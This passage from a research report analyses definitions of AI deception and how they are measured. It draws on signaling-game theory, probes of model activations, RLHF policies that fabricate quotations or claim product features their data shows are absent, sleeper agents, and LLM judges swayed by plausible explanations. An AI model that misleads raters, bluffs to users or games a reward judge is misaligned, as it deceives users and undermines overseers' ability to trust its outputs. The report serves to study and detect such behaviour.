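Definitions of deception that require intent have the strictest requirement for what the model must believe, because an agent can hardly try to make someone believe a falsehood unless it thinks the claim is false.

Some researchers define lying by what the model believes, without requiring that it intend to deceive. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) use the definition from the Liars' Bench benchmark, under which a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. The model's belief is whatever it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. This definition excludes hallucination, in which a model makes something up without believing otherwise.

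Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *AI Deception*, also set intention aside and start from the theory of animal signals. On their definition, a signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
3. The receiver's belief is out of line with the *sender's* belief, though it may not be false.

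The third condition reintroduces a knowledge requirement. If a model argues for option B and the rater comes to believe it, the definitions classify the case differently.

| Right option | What the model believes | Moves the rater away from the truth? | Rater's belief differs from the model's? | A lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | A | No | Yes | Yes |
| A | B | Yes | No | No |
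| A | Neither | Yes | No belief to compare | No |

In the second row, the model argues against its own belief and happens to be right. The rater ends up believing the truth, so Skyrms's first condition fails, but the survey's third condition is met. In the third row, the model makes a sincere mistake and convinces the rater, so Skyrms's first condition is met and the survey's third condition fails.

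The last row resembles a hallucination, which Chen and colleagues place outside deception because it reflects a lack of capability and brings the model no benefit from the receiver. But they treat a hallucination as deception if it becomes more likely when it benefits the model, recurs in similar contexts, and demonstrably changes what the receiver believes and does. None of these criteria refers to the sender's belief. An invented quotation could therefore meet them all even if the model had no belief for the third condition to compare, so anyone using the survey's definition must decide which test takes priority. The criteria for hallucinations are easier to apply to RLHF because an experimenter can measure all of them without deciding what a model believes.

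### Access without knowledge

Functional definitions still require the sender's signal to depend on the state in some way. In the standard signaling game, the sender observes the state and chooses a signal accordingly, but the mathematics requires only the dependence. In the mating game, a male's quality affects whether he displays, and the analysis is the same whether or not he knows his own quality.

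Without any such dependence, the signal can't be misinformation in Skyrms's sense. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | m) = P(m | s) × P(s) / P(m)

If nothing the model receives, in training or in the prompt, depends on the state, the model is equally likely to send signal m in every state s. Then P(m | s) equals P(m), so P(s | m) equals P(s). Because the signal doesn't change the probability of any state, it isn't misleading under Skyrms's rule or Fallis and Lewis's.

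A rater can end up further from the truth even if the model doesn't know that its answer is wrong. Suppose a model picks one of two options by tossing a coin and argues so well that the rater always becomes 80% sure of its choice. The rater gains 0.68 bits when the choice is right and loses 1.32 bits when it is wrong, for an average loss of 0.32 bits. All of this loss comes from misreading the answers, because they gave the rater no reason to move from 50%.

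The truncated passages come close to this case. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each shortened passage was enough to *determine* the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it helped. The opening of a story might make one option 60% likely. If the policy always chose the likelier option, a wrong choice would slightly mislead even a calibrated rater, lowering the probability they assign to the right option from 50% to 40%.

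The conclusion also depends on which senders the experimenter counts together. Suppose half of all persuasive answers come from a model that reads the whole passage and is right 90% of the time, and half come from a model that guesses and is right 50% of the time. Persuasive answers are then right 70% of the time. If a rater can't tell the two models apart, a wrong answer from the guesser lowers the probability the rater should assign to the right option from 50% to 30%. The guesser misleads without having read the passage because its answers look like those of a model that has. Ordinary users may well be in the rater's position, since they see fluent answers from many systems.

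The definition of the state matters even more. If the state is whether the passage contains a particular sentence, a sentence the policy made up starts with nearly no chance of being there. Once the policy presents it as a quotation, the warranted probability that it is in the passage rises to the share of such quotations that are genuine, say 40%. The invented statistics about open-access journals can therefore be misinformation about what the passage contains, even if the policy had no information about which option was right.

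### Four tests of knowing

"Knowing" covers several things that an experimenter can test separately.

| Test | What a positive result shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model's input settles the question | The truth was available | The model may be unable to find or use it. A negative result can also mislead, because the model may remember the answer from training |
| A probe decodes the truth from the model's internal activity | Information related to the truth is present inside the model | The probe may be reading the wording or the task, and the model may never use the information |
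| The model answers correctly when asked differently | The model can produce the truth | The correct answer may be luck, or the new prompt may have supplied a clue |
| The model's written reasoning states the truth before it answers wrongly | The truth was in the text the model was continuing | The reasoning may not be what determined the answer, and its absence proves nothing |

Luck is a serious problem when there are only two options. A model that guesses at random has a 1-in-32 chance of answering five rewordings of a question correctly if its guesses are independent, but they may not be. For example, a model that always chooses B will pass all five whenever B is right. Swapping the order of the options exposes this pattern, so an experimenter should do it before crediting a model with a belief.

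Even a model that passes all four tests may not have given the wrong answer *because* it was wrong, and an intentional account of deception also requires evidence that it did.

### The probe that failed

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a probe could detect their trained policy's wrong answers. They started from a method that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used on a "sleeper agent", a model fine-tuned to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

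The method uses just two short examples, in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful and it answers yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction, and the probe scores each new output by how far its activations lie along that direction. The probe's AUC on the sleeper agent was 99.3%, where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues replaced the direction with a small neural network, tried many settings, and reported the best result, which was still not much better than chance on the RLHF policy. Picking the best of many attempts tends to inflate a score, so bad luck is unlikely to explain this probe's failure.

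Perhaps the probe found nothing because the policy contained no information about whether its answers were wrong. This is plausible for questions about a passage that the policy mostly did not receive. It is less obvious for programs, because the policy received most of the problem descriptions in full, though a policy that is weak at programming may fail to detect its own bugs.

The probe could also have been measuring the wrong thing, since a denial of being helpful has little in common with a faulty argument. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows how much such a mismatch can matter. A probe trained on 4,026 true and false statements about general facts scored 0.947 on other such statements, but only 0.434 at telling fabricated citations from real ones in answers by Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. That was no better than probes trained on shuffled labels.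 A second probe, trained on citations from half of the questions and tested on the other half, scored 0.886.

The model's activations therefore differed between its fabricated citations and its real ones, but the general truth probe didn't detect the difference. Question difficulty doesn't explain the second probe's success, because a probe for difficulty scored only 0.522 on the same citations. Naboulsi doesn't conclude that the model knew which citations were fake. A real title may be more familiar to it than an invented one. He also used a compressed copy of the model and never ran the planned test on its 70-billion-parameter version.

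The sleeper agent may also have been too easy to detect. Its trigger may put the whole model into an unusual state that a probe can recognise without detecting any knowledge that the program is wrong. Al Zami and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues, which found that models fine-tuned to lie often don't hold the belief they are supposed to be denying. A probe that flags such a model may be detecting the effects of fine-tuning rather than deception.

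Training a probe on right and wrong answers from the RLHF policy itself would help separate these explanations. If the probe succeeded on programs but failed on questions about missing passages, the missing information would probably explain the failure. The experimenter would still have to check that the probe wasn't just detecting the style of the answers.

### When a probe score misleads

A score far below chance does not necessarily mean that a model has learned to hide the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which it would be wrong to infer this from such a score. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) with rewards until it lied to the rival every time.

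He then trained a probe for the secret value using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the secret value and the answer the game called for were always the same, so the data didn't determine which one the probe would learn. On conversations with rivals, it scored 0.006, which is almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the secret value. However, the prompt had stated that value, so the probe may only have read a retained copy of the prompt.

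This doesn't directly explain the result on the RLHF policy, because a probe that scores near chance is uninformative, not backwards. But it is a reason not to train a probe only on honest answers and then interpret a low score as ignorance or concealment.

Wording causes a similar problem. Al Zami and colleagues studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. Some lies and some honest denials used the same words, "I do not know the answer." Directions built from the activations of models playing honest and deceptive characters mostly tracked the wording of a denial. When the wording was identical, the three main directions distinguished lies from honest denials no better than random directions did on two of four models.

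They also built a direction for whether the model knows the answer. They gave each model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places, and wrote the same denial after every question so that any difference in activations could come only from the questions. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. A similar test would suit the truncated passages, where a key question is whether the policy's activations reflect that it lacks the evidence it claims to have.

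Other work suggests that better training data could make probes more reliable. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) attributes much of their fragility to how researchers train them, and reports that varying the style of the training text improves them. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that models represent truth along several directions, some specific to one subject. If so, an experimenter would need a new probe for each kind of answer.

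A probe with a high AUC can also have a low detection rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed text that Google's Gemini had written. It therefore detected a property of the text as GLM processed it, which can't show what Gemini knew.

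### *Machine Bullshit*

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model claims with both the information it was given and the belief it expresses when asked differently. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to the truth. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

Liang and colleagues' main experiment uses 1,200 shopping scenarios. A user wants a product with a certain feature, and the model has a table of product details that the user can't see. The researchers made three versions of the table, in which the cheapest product's feature was present, absent or not listed. Another language model classified what the first model claimed about the feature. The rates below are for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

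| What the model's table showed | Claimed the feature was present | Said it was unknown | Claimed it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not listed | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The bottom row is the clearest evidence here of a preference-trained model contradicting its input. The input showed that the feature was absent, but after RLHF the model claimed it was present about two-thirds of the time. In the middle row, the feature wasn't listed, so the model had no access to the truth and bluffed. RLHF raised the odds of a false or unsupported "yes" about 21-fold when the feature wasn't listed and about 16-fold when it was absent, and the difference between these increases was statistically significant. Lacking the answer made the problem worse, but the problem also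 occurred when the input contained the answer.

The same figures show that a "yes" became much less informative after RLHF. If the three versions are equally common, as they were in the experiment, a "yes" before RLHF meant a 73% chance that the table listed the feature as present. Afterwards it meant only a 39% chance, barely above the one-third that a shopper could assume without asking. Each false "yes" is therefore less misleading to a shopper who knows this, but a shopper who still trusts the model as much as before gets almost six times as many of them when the feature is absent.

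To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability it gave to the first token of the answer. Their Bullshit Index then compares this belief with the model's explicit claims:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = (mean belief when claiming "true" − mean belief when claiming "false") / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, q is the share of claims that are "true", and r is the correlation between belief and claim. The Bullshit Index is near 1 when the claims hardly follow the beliefs and near 0 when they follow them closely, either honestly (r near +1) or in reverse (r near −1). A perfectly consistent liar therefore has a low index.

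RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

The index can also rise because a model becomes more willing to say yes, even if it isn't indifferent to the truth. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it claims "true" whenever its belief is above 0.5, its index is 0.13. If it claims "true" whenever its belief is above 0.1, its index is 0.48, although belief still determines every claim. The reported rise could therefore come from a greater willingness to say yes, without any indifference. The shopping results suggest a mixture of the two, because the trained model still claimed that the feature was present more often when it was (97.8%) than when it wasn't (67.9%).

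The belief measure relies on a multiple-choice question, which is a different task from advising a customer, and the probability of the first token may reflect how the model handles that format rather than what it believes. The bottom row of the table doesn't depend on this measure, since it compares claims only with the information the model had.

Liang and colleagues also looked for forms of misleading speech that needn't contain a false statement. One is paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high risks. In the shopping task, paltering rose by 57.8% after RLHF and unverified claims by 55.6%. Paltering's estimated effect on the value shoppers got from their decisions also worsened, from −0.49 to −0.89, while the effect of unverified claims hardly changed. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, all the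 forms they measured rose by only 8% to 10%.

A language model assigned these labels, and people barely agreed with one another about them (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement). The counts of paltering are therefore much less reliable than the counts in the shopping table, whose three kinds of claim are far easier to identify.

### Reading the model's reasoning

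Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that writes "the table shows no such feature" and then tells the customer the feature is there comes close to meeting the intentional definition. Chen and colleagues note that some researchers treat such reasoning as a stand-in for beliefs and intentions, but that whether it reveals genuine intention remains uncertain.

According to Al Zami and colleagues, Cooney's team built new lying models and verified that they held the beliefs they denied. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models, but a language model that read the models' written reasoning remained effective.

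Reasoning doesn't make answers honest, though. When Liang and colleagues had models reason before answering, paltering and empty rhetoric became more common. In GPT-4o mini, paltering rose by 11.5% and empty rhetoric by 20.9%. The QuALITY policy produced no such reasoning, because it chose an option first and then argued for it.

An experimenter could instead change what that policy has access to. Without further training, the policy would answer the same questions with no passage, with only the opening, and with an excerpt that settles the answer. (A whole passage is too long for Llama 2.) Raters would then judge its arguments for the same wrong options. If they accepted those arguments equally often in all three conditions, the policy's persuasiveness would not depend on having the truth. If the policy still argued for the wrong option when given the settling excerpt, but chose the right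 one when asked plainly with the options in either order, its developers couldn't fix the problem by supplying the missing text, because the model could already give the right answer and didn't.

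## Can a reward model or a model judge stand in for the human receiver?

A language model can replace the human receiver in exploratory work, but only a comparison with people can show whether the same answers mislead both. An experimenter who wants to know what training reinforced should measure the reward model directly, because it is the receiver whose scores shape training.

Model receivers avoid several problems with human raters. A model judge (a language model prompted to assess another model's answer) can report its credence from the passage alone, then again in a fresh session with the answer added. The second session doesn't include the first number, so the judge can't adjust its second report to be consistent with it. The experimenter can also remove the argument, swap the options or replace a quotation, and repeat the measurement thousands of times at little cost.

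A model judge should be calibrated if it is used to estimate what an answer warrants, P(s | m). If it is used to predict what raters will come to believe, Q(s | m), it should reproduce their mistakes, so a perfectly calibrated judge would predict an overconfident rater's beliefs poorly.

### Why a reward isn't a credence

Reward models often learn from comparisons, such as the Chatbot Arena votes. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score r and assumes that

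P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If a reward model scores answer A 2 points higher than answer B, that means an 88% chance that a person prefers A. This holds whether the scores are 7 and 5 or −3 and −5, and whether or not either answer is right. If both are wrong, the 88% is only the chance that a person prefers one wrong answer to the other.

Developers fit the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect that probability, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes nothing. A wrong answer to one question can therefore outscore a right answer to another without the reward model rating it as more likely to be right. RLHF doesn't determine the constant either, because adding c to every reward for a prompt multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z by exp(c/β) in the formula for the best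 policy, and the factor cancels out.

A reward model that learns from verdicts on single answers could output the probability that a person accepts an answer, which differs from the probability that the answer is right. In the invented example from earlier sections, raters accept every persuasive answer from the trained policy, but only 53.6% of those answers are right. A reward model that imitated the raters perfectly would give each of these answers a probability of 100%.

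Differences in reward are still useful for measuring what a feature of an answer does. If adding a fabricated quotation to a wrong answer raises its score by 1.5, the reward model predicts that 82% of people would prefer the version with the quotation. The experimenter can measure this effect on the receiver that controls training without knowing anyone's credence.

### Reading a judge's credence

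A researcher can ask a judge about the state itself. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of measuring a judge's confidence.

| Reading | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible verdicts, such as "correct" and "incorrect" | Often very close to 0 or 1, and many companies withhold it |
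| Stated confidence | Ask for a number along with the verdict | Depends on the wording of the prompt |
| Repeated sampling | Ask ten times with some randomness and count the verdicts | Measures consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time looks certain |

The token method uses the same logistic curve as Bradley-Terry. The model gives each possible next token a raw score, and a gap of 2 between "correct" and "incorrect" becomes 88% for "correct". Because the two scores belong to two verdicts on one answer rather than to two answers, the result can be a credence that the answer is right.

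Researchers often check calibration by sorting verdicts into groups by confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 40 verdicts at 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 points. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, a model can be well calibrated on one reading and badly on another, so the experimenter has to check the reading the study will use.

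Tian and colleagues tested 14 judges on pairs of responses, one correct and one subtly wrong. Most were overconfident. GPT-4o's calibration error was 39 points for stated confidence, 47 for repeated sampling and 45 for token probabilities, while the best judge's error for stated confidence was about 12. Something other than poor judgment, such as the way replies were scored, may have inflated the larger errors, because several judges were right far less often than the 50% expected from guessing (Mistral-Nemo was right 20% of the time).

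Token probabilities have become harder to use. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that they exceed 0.999 when judges give their verdicts in a structured format. A before-and-after comparison then shows only whether the verdict flipped, a limitation that measuring credences was supposed to remove. On three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities were higher on average when the judge was wrong. They are also becoming less available. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities, Google's Gemini models stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

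A model judge's stated confidence is more reliable than it used to be. Hsiao had ten models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. With a standard prompt, their calibration errors ranged from 8 to 18 points. Hsiao then warned the judges that they had been overconfident in the past and told them to argue both sides before deciding. The errors fell to between 3 and 14 points, and nearly all of the improvement came from the warning.

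A sentence containing no evidence about the text changed the judge's credence in it. This is good for calibration but makes belief harder to measure. An experimenter should fix the prompt in advance and use the same wording before and after the judge sees the answer.

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence accurately. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this with a version of the Brier score, which penalises the model according to the probability it gives to each possible confidence figure. The penalty is lowest when the model outputs the figure closest to its true chance of being right. This scoring works like the payment rules for human raters, but with a training signal instead of money.

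A stand-in that is well calibrated on ordinary answers may be poorly calibrated on a trained policy's answers, since training favours wrong answers that look right. Calibration should therefore be checked separately for each policy, with both right and wrong answers in each policy's sample.

### What persuades a judge

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 judges the same answers with and without an explanation, a comparison that the human study by Wen and colleagues lacked. Each item had an image, a question about it and GPT-5.4 mini's answer, which was wrong in 96 cases and right in 84. The judges could always see the image, so they could check the answer themselves.

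| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| A plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| The reasoning that produced the answer | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

Explanations made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Cai and colleagues measured a judge's threshold for accepting an answer separately from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With explanations, the threshold clearly dropped, but the ability showed no clear change on average. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden most of this effect. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones.

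By these figures, the judges accepted many more answers when given plain justifications, but the share of accepted answers that were right fell slightly, from 53.8% without explanations to 52.1% with plain justifications.

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats and dense information, but were no more effective on average than plain justifications. How rhetorical a technique sounded did not correlate with how many wrong answers it led the judges to accept. Text that looked like an explanation but had no content made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. The judges seem to be persuaded by specific support for the answer, which is consistent with Wen and colleagues' raters being persuaded by fabricated quotations.

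Judges also differed in how they handled wrong answers. The eight open models accepted wrong answers with explanations about 20 percentage points more often than those without, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted them less often. GPT-5.4 mini, which had written all the answers, rejected only 17.7% of the wrong ones even without explanations, the lowest share of any judge. A judge from the same family as the sender may share its blind spots, so a study of deception should use a judge from a different family.

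Steyvers and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. Their credences rose with longer explanations, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The tasks were too different to compare the sizes of the two effects, but both kinds of receiver seem to treat the presence of an explanation as evidence.

Reward models can have related weaknesses. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a policy exploited a reward model by writing longer but worse answers. The reward model had been trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Wen and colleagues also cite evidence that people approve flawed answers that are long or assertive. Reward models can inherit this preference.

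Sycophancy is an older example. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that preference models (reward models trained on comparisons) sometimes favoured convincingly written sycophantic answers over correct ones. Wen and colleagues note that the human part of that work used a prompt instructing the model to deceive people, which makes it weaker evidence about ordinary training. Not every reward model encourages flattery. OpenAI believed that its main reward had been limiting sycophancy until the 2025 update to GPT-4o weakened that reward's influence. Cai and colleagues' newer results concern plausible support for an answer rather than flattery, but they suggest that many current judges still accept wrong answers when they are written convincingly.

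### How closely a stand-in tracks people

In the programming run, which provides the best direct comparison, the two-test rule predicted a rater's verdicts almost as well as another rater did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). If raters' errors are independent, there is still room for improvement, because a perfect prediction of the average rater would correlate with a single rater at √0.63, or 0.79.

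The rule and the raters both tend to accept correct programs, but that can't explain all of their agreement. If correctness were the only thing connecting them, their correlation would be the product of their separate correlations with correctness. The raters' correlation with correctness is 0.49, so the product couldn't exceed 0.49. The actual correlation between the rule and the raters is 0.59.

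The extra agreement must come from wrong programs. Every correct program passes the two easy tests, so the rule accepts all correct programs and can't predict which of them raters will reject. Raters must therefore have been more likely to accept wrong programs that passed the two tests than ones that failed them.

Suppose that 35% of programs are correct, the rule accepts 60% of all programs and raters accept 50%. Correctness alone would then produce a correlation of 0.29 between their verdicts. To reach 0.59, raters would have to accept about 61% of the wrong programs that pass the two tests and 14% of those that fail. These percentages are hypothetical, but the real correlations show that a crude automatic check can predict which wrong answers people accept.

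This success may not carry over to open-ended arguments, which lack the simple tests that both the rule and the raters relied on. Cheng and You (2025) report in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* that Durmus and colleagues had earlier found that models' scores for an argument's persuasiveness did not correlate well with people's judgments.

### What the receiver can see

A judge's errors also depend on its access to evidence. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContextRL* with answers to questions about images. They collected 30,000 responses that reached the right final answer through faulty reasoning. They call these false positives, but they aren't false acceptances in this report's terms because the final answer is right. They then counted how many of these responses two reward models flagged as wrong.

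| Reward model | No reference material | Correct final answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 46% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 51% | 55% | 82% |

The full solution helped much more than the extra parameters did. The final answer helped very little because every response in the test already agreed with it. One response gave the correct total of four horses but missed a real horse and included one that didn't exist, a mistake that can't be detected from the total alone.

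The choice of test responses favoured showing the reward model the full solution. Lu and colleagues built the test from responses that their reward model had rejected when shown the full solution, and kept only those that a larger model also rejected. People who checked 1,000 of them confirmed errors in 95.8%, so most of the labels are sound, but the test contained few faulty responses that a reward model with the solution would miss. It also contained almost no sound reasoning. A reward model that rejected everything would have scored 100%, so the table can't show how much of the increase came from better detection and how much from greater strictness.

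The QuALITY reward model, which lacked the passage, had less evidence than the raters. A model judge with the whole passage may have more evidence than they did, since it can process all of the text in the time a rater needs to skim it. The experimenter could give judges different amounts of the passage and find out which judge best predicts people's verdicts on wrong answers.

### Language models in both roles

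Cheng and You used language models as both sender and receiver. Their work draws on Bayesian persuasion, a theory by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In this theory, the sender publicly commits to a rule for choosing signals, and a rational receiver interprets each signal correctly.

Like the adapted raters in the invented example, such a receiver can still accept many wrong answers. Suppose 30% of answers are right and a rater accepts any answer with at least a 50% chance of being right. If the sender makes all the right answers and three-sevenths of the wrong ones sound persuasive, then 60% of answers sound persuasive and half of those are right. The rater accepts every persuasive answer, which is twice as many answers as are right. However, the rater's average credence is still 30% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%), because a sender can't raise a rational receiver's credence on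 average, even when it changes what the receiver does.

In Cheng and You's experiments, the sender argued for a contested claim, and the receiver rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7. These are the average gains in support with DeepSeek-R1 as the sender.

| Receiver | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +0.23 | +1.27 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +0.71 | +1.06 |
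| Mistral, 7 billion | +1.48 | +1.81 |

The same sender's gain after one round was more than six times as large with Mistral as with Llama. A result from one model receiver therefore provides little evidence of how large the effect would be for another, let alone for a person.

The consistent rise in support also suggests that the receivers weren't rational in the theory's sense, unless they had underrated the claims at the start. The prompt may have contributed to the rise, because it warned the receiver that the sender had designed the message to influence it but also said that the sender used information objectively. An experimenter could vary that instruction to measure how much of the effect depends on trust, which is much harder to control in people.

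Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama sender against the Llama receiver. With one of their two training algorithms, the sender's gain after three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Against Mistral, which was not used in training, it rose from 1.34 to 1.67. Persuasive habits learned on one model receiver can therefore work on another. This indirectly supports Wen and colleagues' idea that a policy trained to satisfy a proxy can end up persuading people, but all the receivers here were models.

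Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read conversations and assess the reactions of only the Llama receiver, which was the hardest to persuade in a single round. They judged the direction of its changes reasonable 77% to 85% of the time. This shows that the changes looked plausible to observers, who were not the targets of the arguments. The experiments can't show whether any receiver moved away from the truth, because the claims were matters of opinion with no gold label.

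### What a model receiver can settle

A model judge could serve as the deceived receiver in a complete test of functional deception. The experimenter would use questions with gold labels, record the judge's credence before and after each answer, and reward the policy according to the judge's final credence that the answer is right. The same judge would then form the false belief and supply the reward, which would close the gap between proxy and rater in Wen and colleagues' experiment. If misleading answers become more common during training because they mislead the judge, the policy functionally deceives that judge.

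Testing whether the same answers mislead people requires measuring their credences. The experimenter should have people and the judge assess the same wrong answers with and without the arguments, then compare how much the arguments for each answer shift people's credences and the judge's.

A small set of human judgments can then correct a large set of model judgments. Suppose arguments raise a model judge's credence in 5,000 wrong answers by an average of 12 points. People also assess 200 of these answers, and on those the judge's credence rises by an average of 10 points and people's by 18. Adding the 8-point difference to the judge's 12-point average gives an estimated rise of 20 points for people across all 5,000 answers.

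The number of human judgments this saves depends on r, the correlation between the judge's shifts and people's. With the best weighting and plenty of model data, the experimenter needs about 1 − r² times as many human judgments for the same precision. A correlation of 0.59 would save about a third. In the earlier example, the correlation among wrong programs alone is about 0.5, which would save a quarter.

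The human sample has to include answers from the trained policy, and the experimenter has to collect a new sample whenever the policy trains further against the judge. Training favors whatever raises the judge's score, so it can produce answers that the judge accepts but people would reject at once. A correlation between the judge's and people's judgments measured before training can't rule this out.

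## Does the measured rise in false acceptance meet the definitions of deception?

The measured rise in false acceptance fully meets only definitions that compare the trained policy's answers with other answers the rater could have received. Wen and colleagues had raters judge answers from two policies. Their results can show that raters did worse with one policy than with the other, but not that an answer moved raters away from the truth, because nobody recorded what the raters would have believed without it. Several definitions also require the sender to gain, and the model gained nothing from the raters' verdicts.

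Two more definitions, by Godfrey-Smith and McWhirter, depend on how a signal is normally used.

### Uses that would undermine a signal

Godfrey-Smith discusses a male vervet monkey that gives a false alarm call to interfere with a rival's arrival. This works because alarm calls usually accompany predators. Honest calls are *maintaining* uses, which keep it worthwhile for other monkeys to respond. False calls are *non-maintaining*, because monkeys would stop responding if they became common enough. Godfrey-Smith counts non-maintaining uses as deceptive.

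Fallis and Lewis turn this into a test. A sender's use of a signal in a given state is non-maintaining if sending it more and more often in that state would eventually make a different response better for the receiver. In the invented example from earlier sections, 65% of the trained policy's wrong answers sound persuasive, and adapted raters accept persuasive answers because 53.6% of them are right. If that 65% share rose above 75%, most persuasive answers would be wrong and raters would do better to reject them. The persuasive wrong answers are therefore non-maintaining, which makes them deceptive by this test.

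Fallis and Lewis argue that the test can both miss deception and find it where there is none. They use the game in which males choose where to mate with terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females. Terrestrial females send signal A 7/9 of the time and B otherwise, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females send C. Males go to the beach when they receive either A or B, for an average payoff of 8.

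- When an amphibious female sends A, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9. She misleads him and gets her highest payoff. But the beach would remain his best choice even if amphibious females always sent A, so this use is maintaining.
- When she sends B, the same probability rises to 7/9, so she doesn't mislead him. But if amphibious females sent B more than 8/9 of the time, he would do better in the water, so this use is non-maintaining.

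Martínez (2015), in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, had already challenged the link between deception and undermining with games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information. According to Fallis and Lewis, Martínez counts the use of a signal in a state as non-maintaining only if always sending the signal in that state would lead the receiver to respond to all signals alike. They object that in one of his games the receiver always acts the same way only because no other signal ever arrives. In his example of deception without non-maintaining uses, the receiver still distinguishes between signals but abandons his old response to the deceptive one. Fallis and Lewis count that as undermining, so they reject the counterexample but agree with its conclusion.

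The disagreement would matter for raters who stopped trusting quotations but still paid attention to the rest of an argument. The fabricated quotations would have undermined these raters' earlier trust in quotations, but not their use of arguments in general.

### Misuse of a shared signal

McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, defines deception relative to a population of senders. On Fallis and Lewis's account of the definition, a receiver who can't tell the senders apart responds to their average behaviour. One sender misuses signal m in state s if

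P(s | m from this sender) > P(s | m from the population)

and, for some false state s′,

P(s′ | m from the population) > P(s′ | m from this sender)

A receiver who relies on the average then assigns too little probability to the true state and too much to a false one. Misuse is deceptive if the sender also benefits, which by Skyrms's test means that the sender does better than it would have if the receiver had known the true state.

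This suits the experiment, because raters didn't know which policy had written an answer. In the invented example, 42% of persuasive answers from an equal mixture of the two policies are wrong, compared with 46.4% of those from the trained policy. The trained policy's persuasive wrong answers are therefore misuse. Oddly, the reference policy's persuasive right answers, which raters trust too little, also count as misuse. Only the benefit condition keeps these right answers from counting as deception, since a rater who knew the answer was right would have accepted it anyway.

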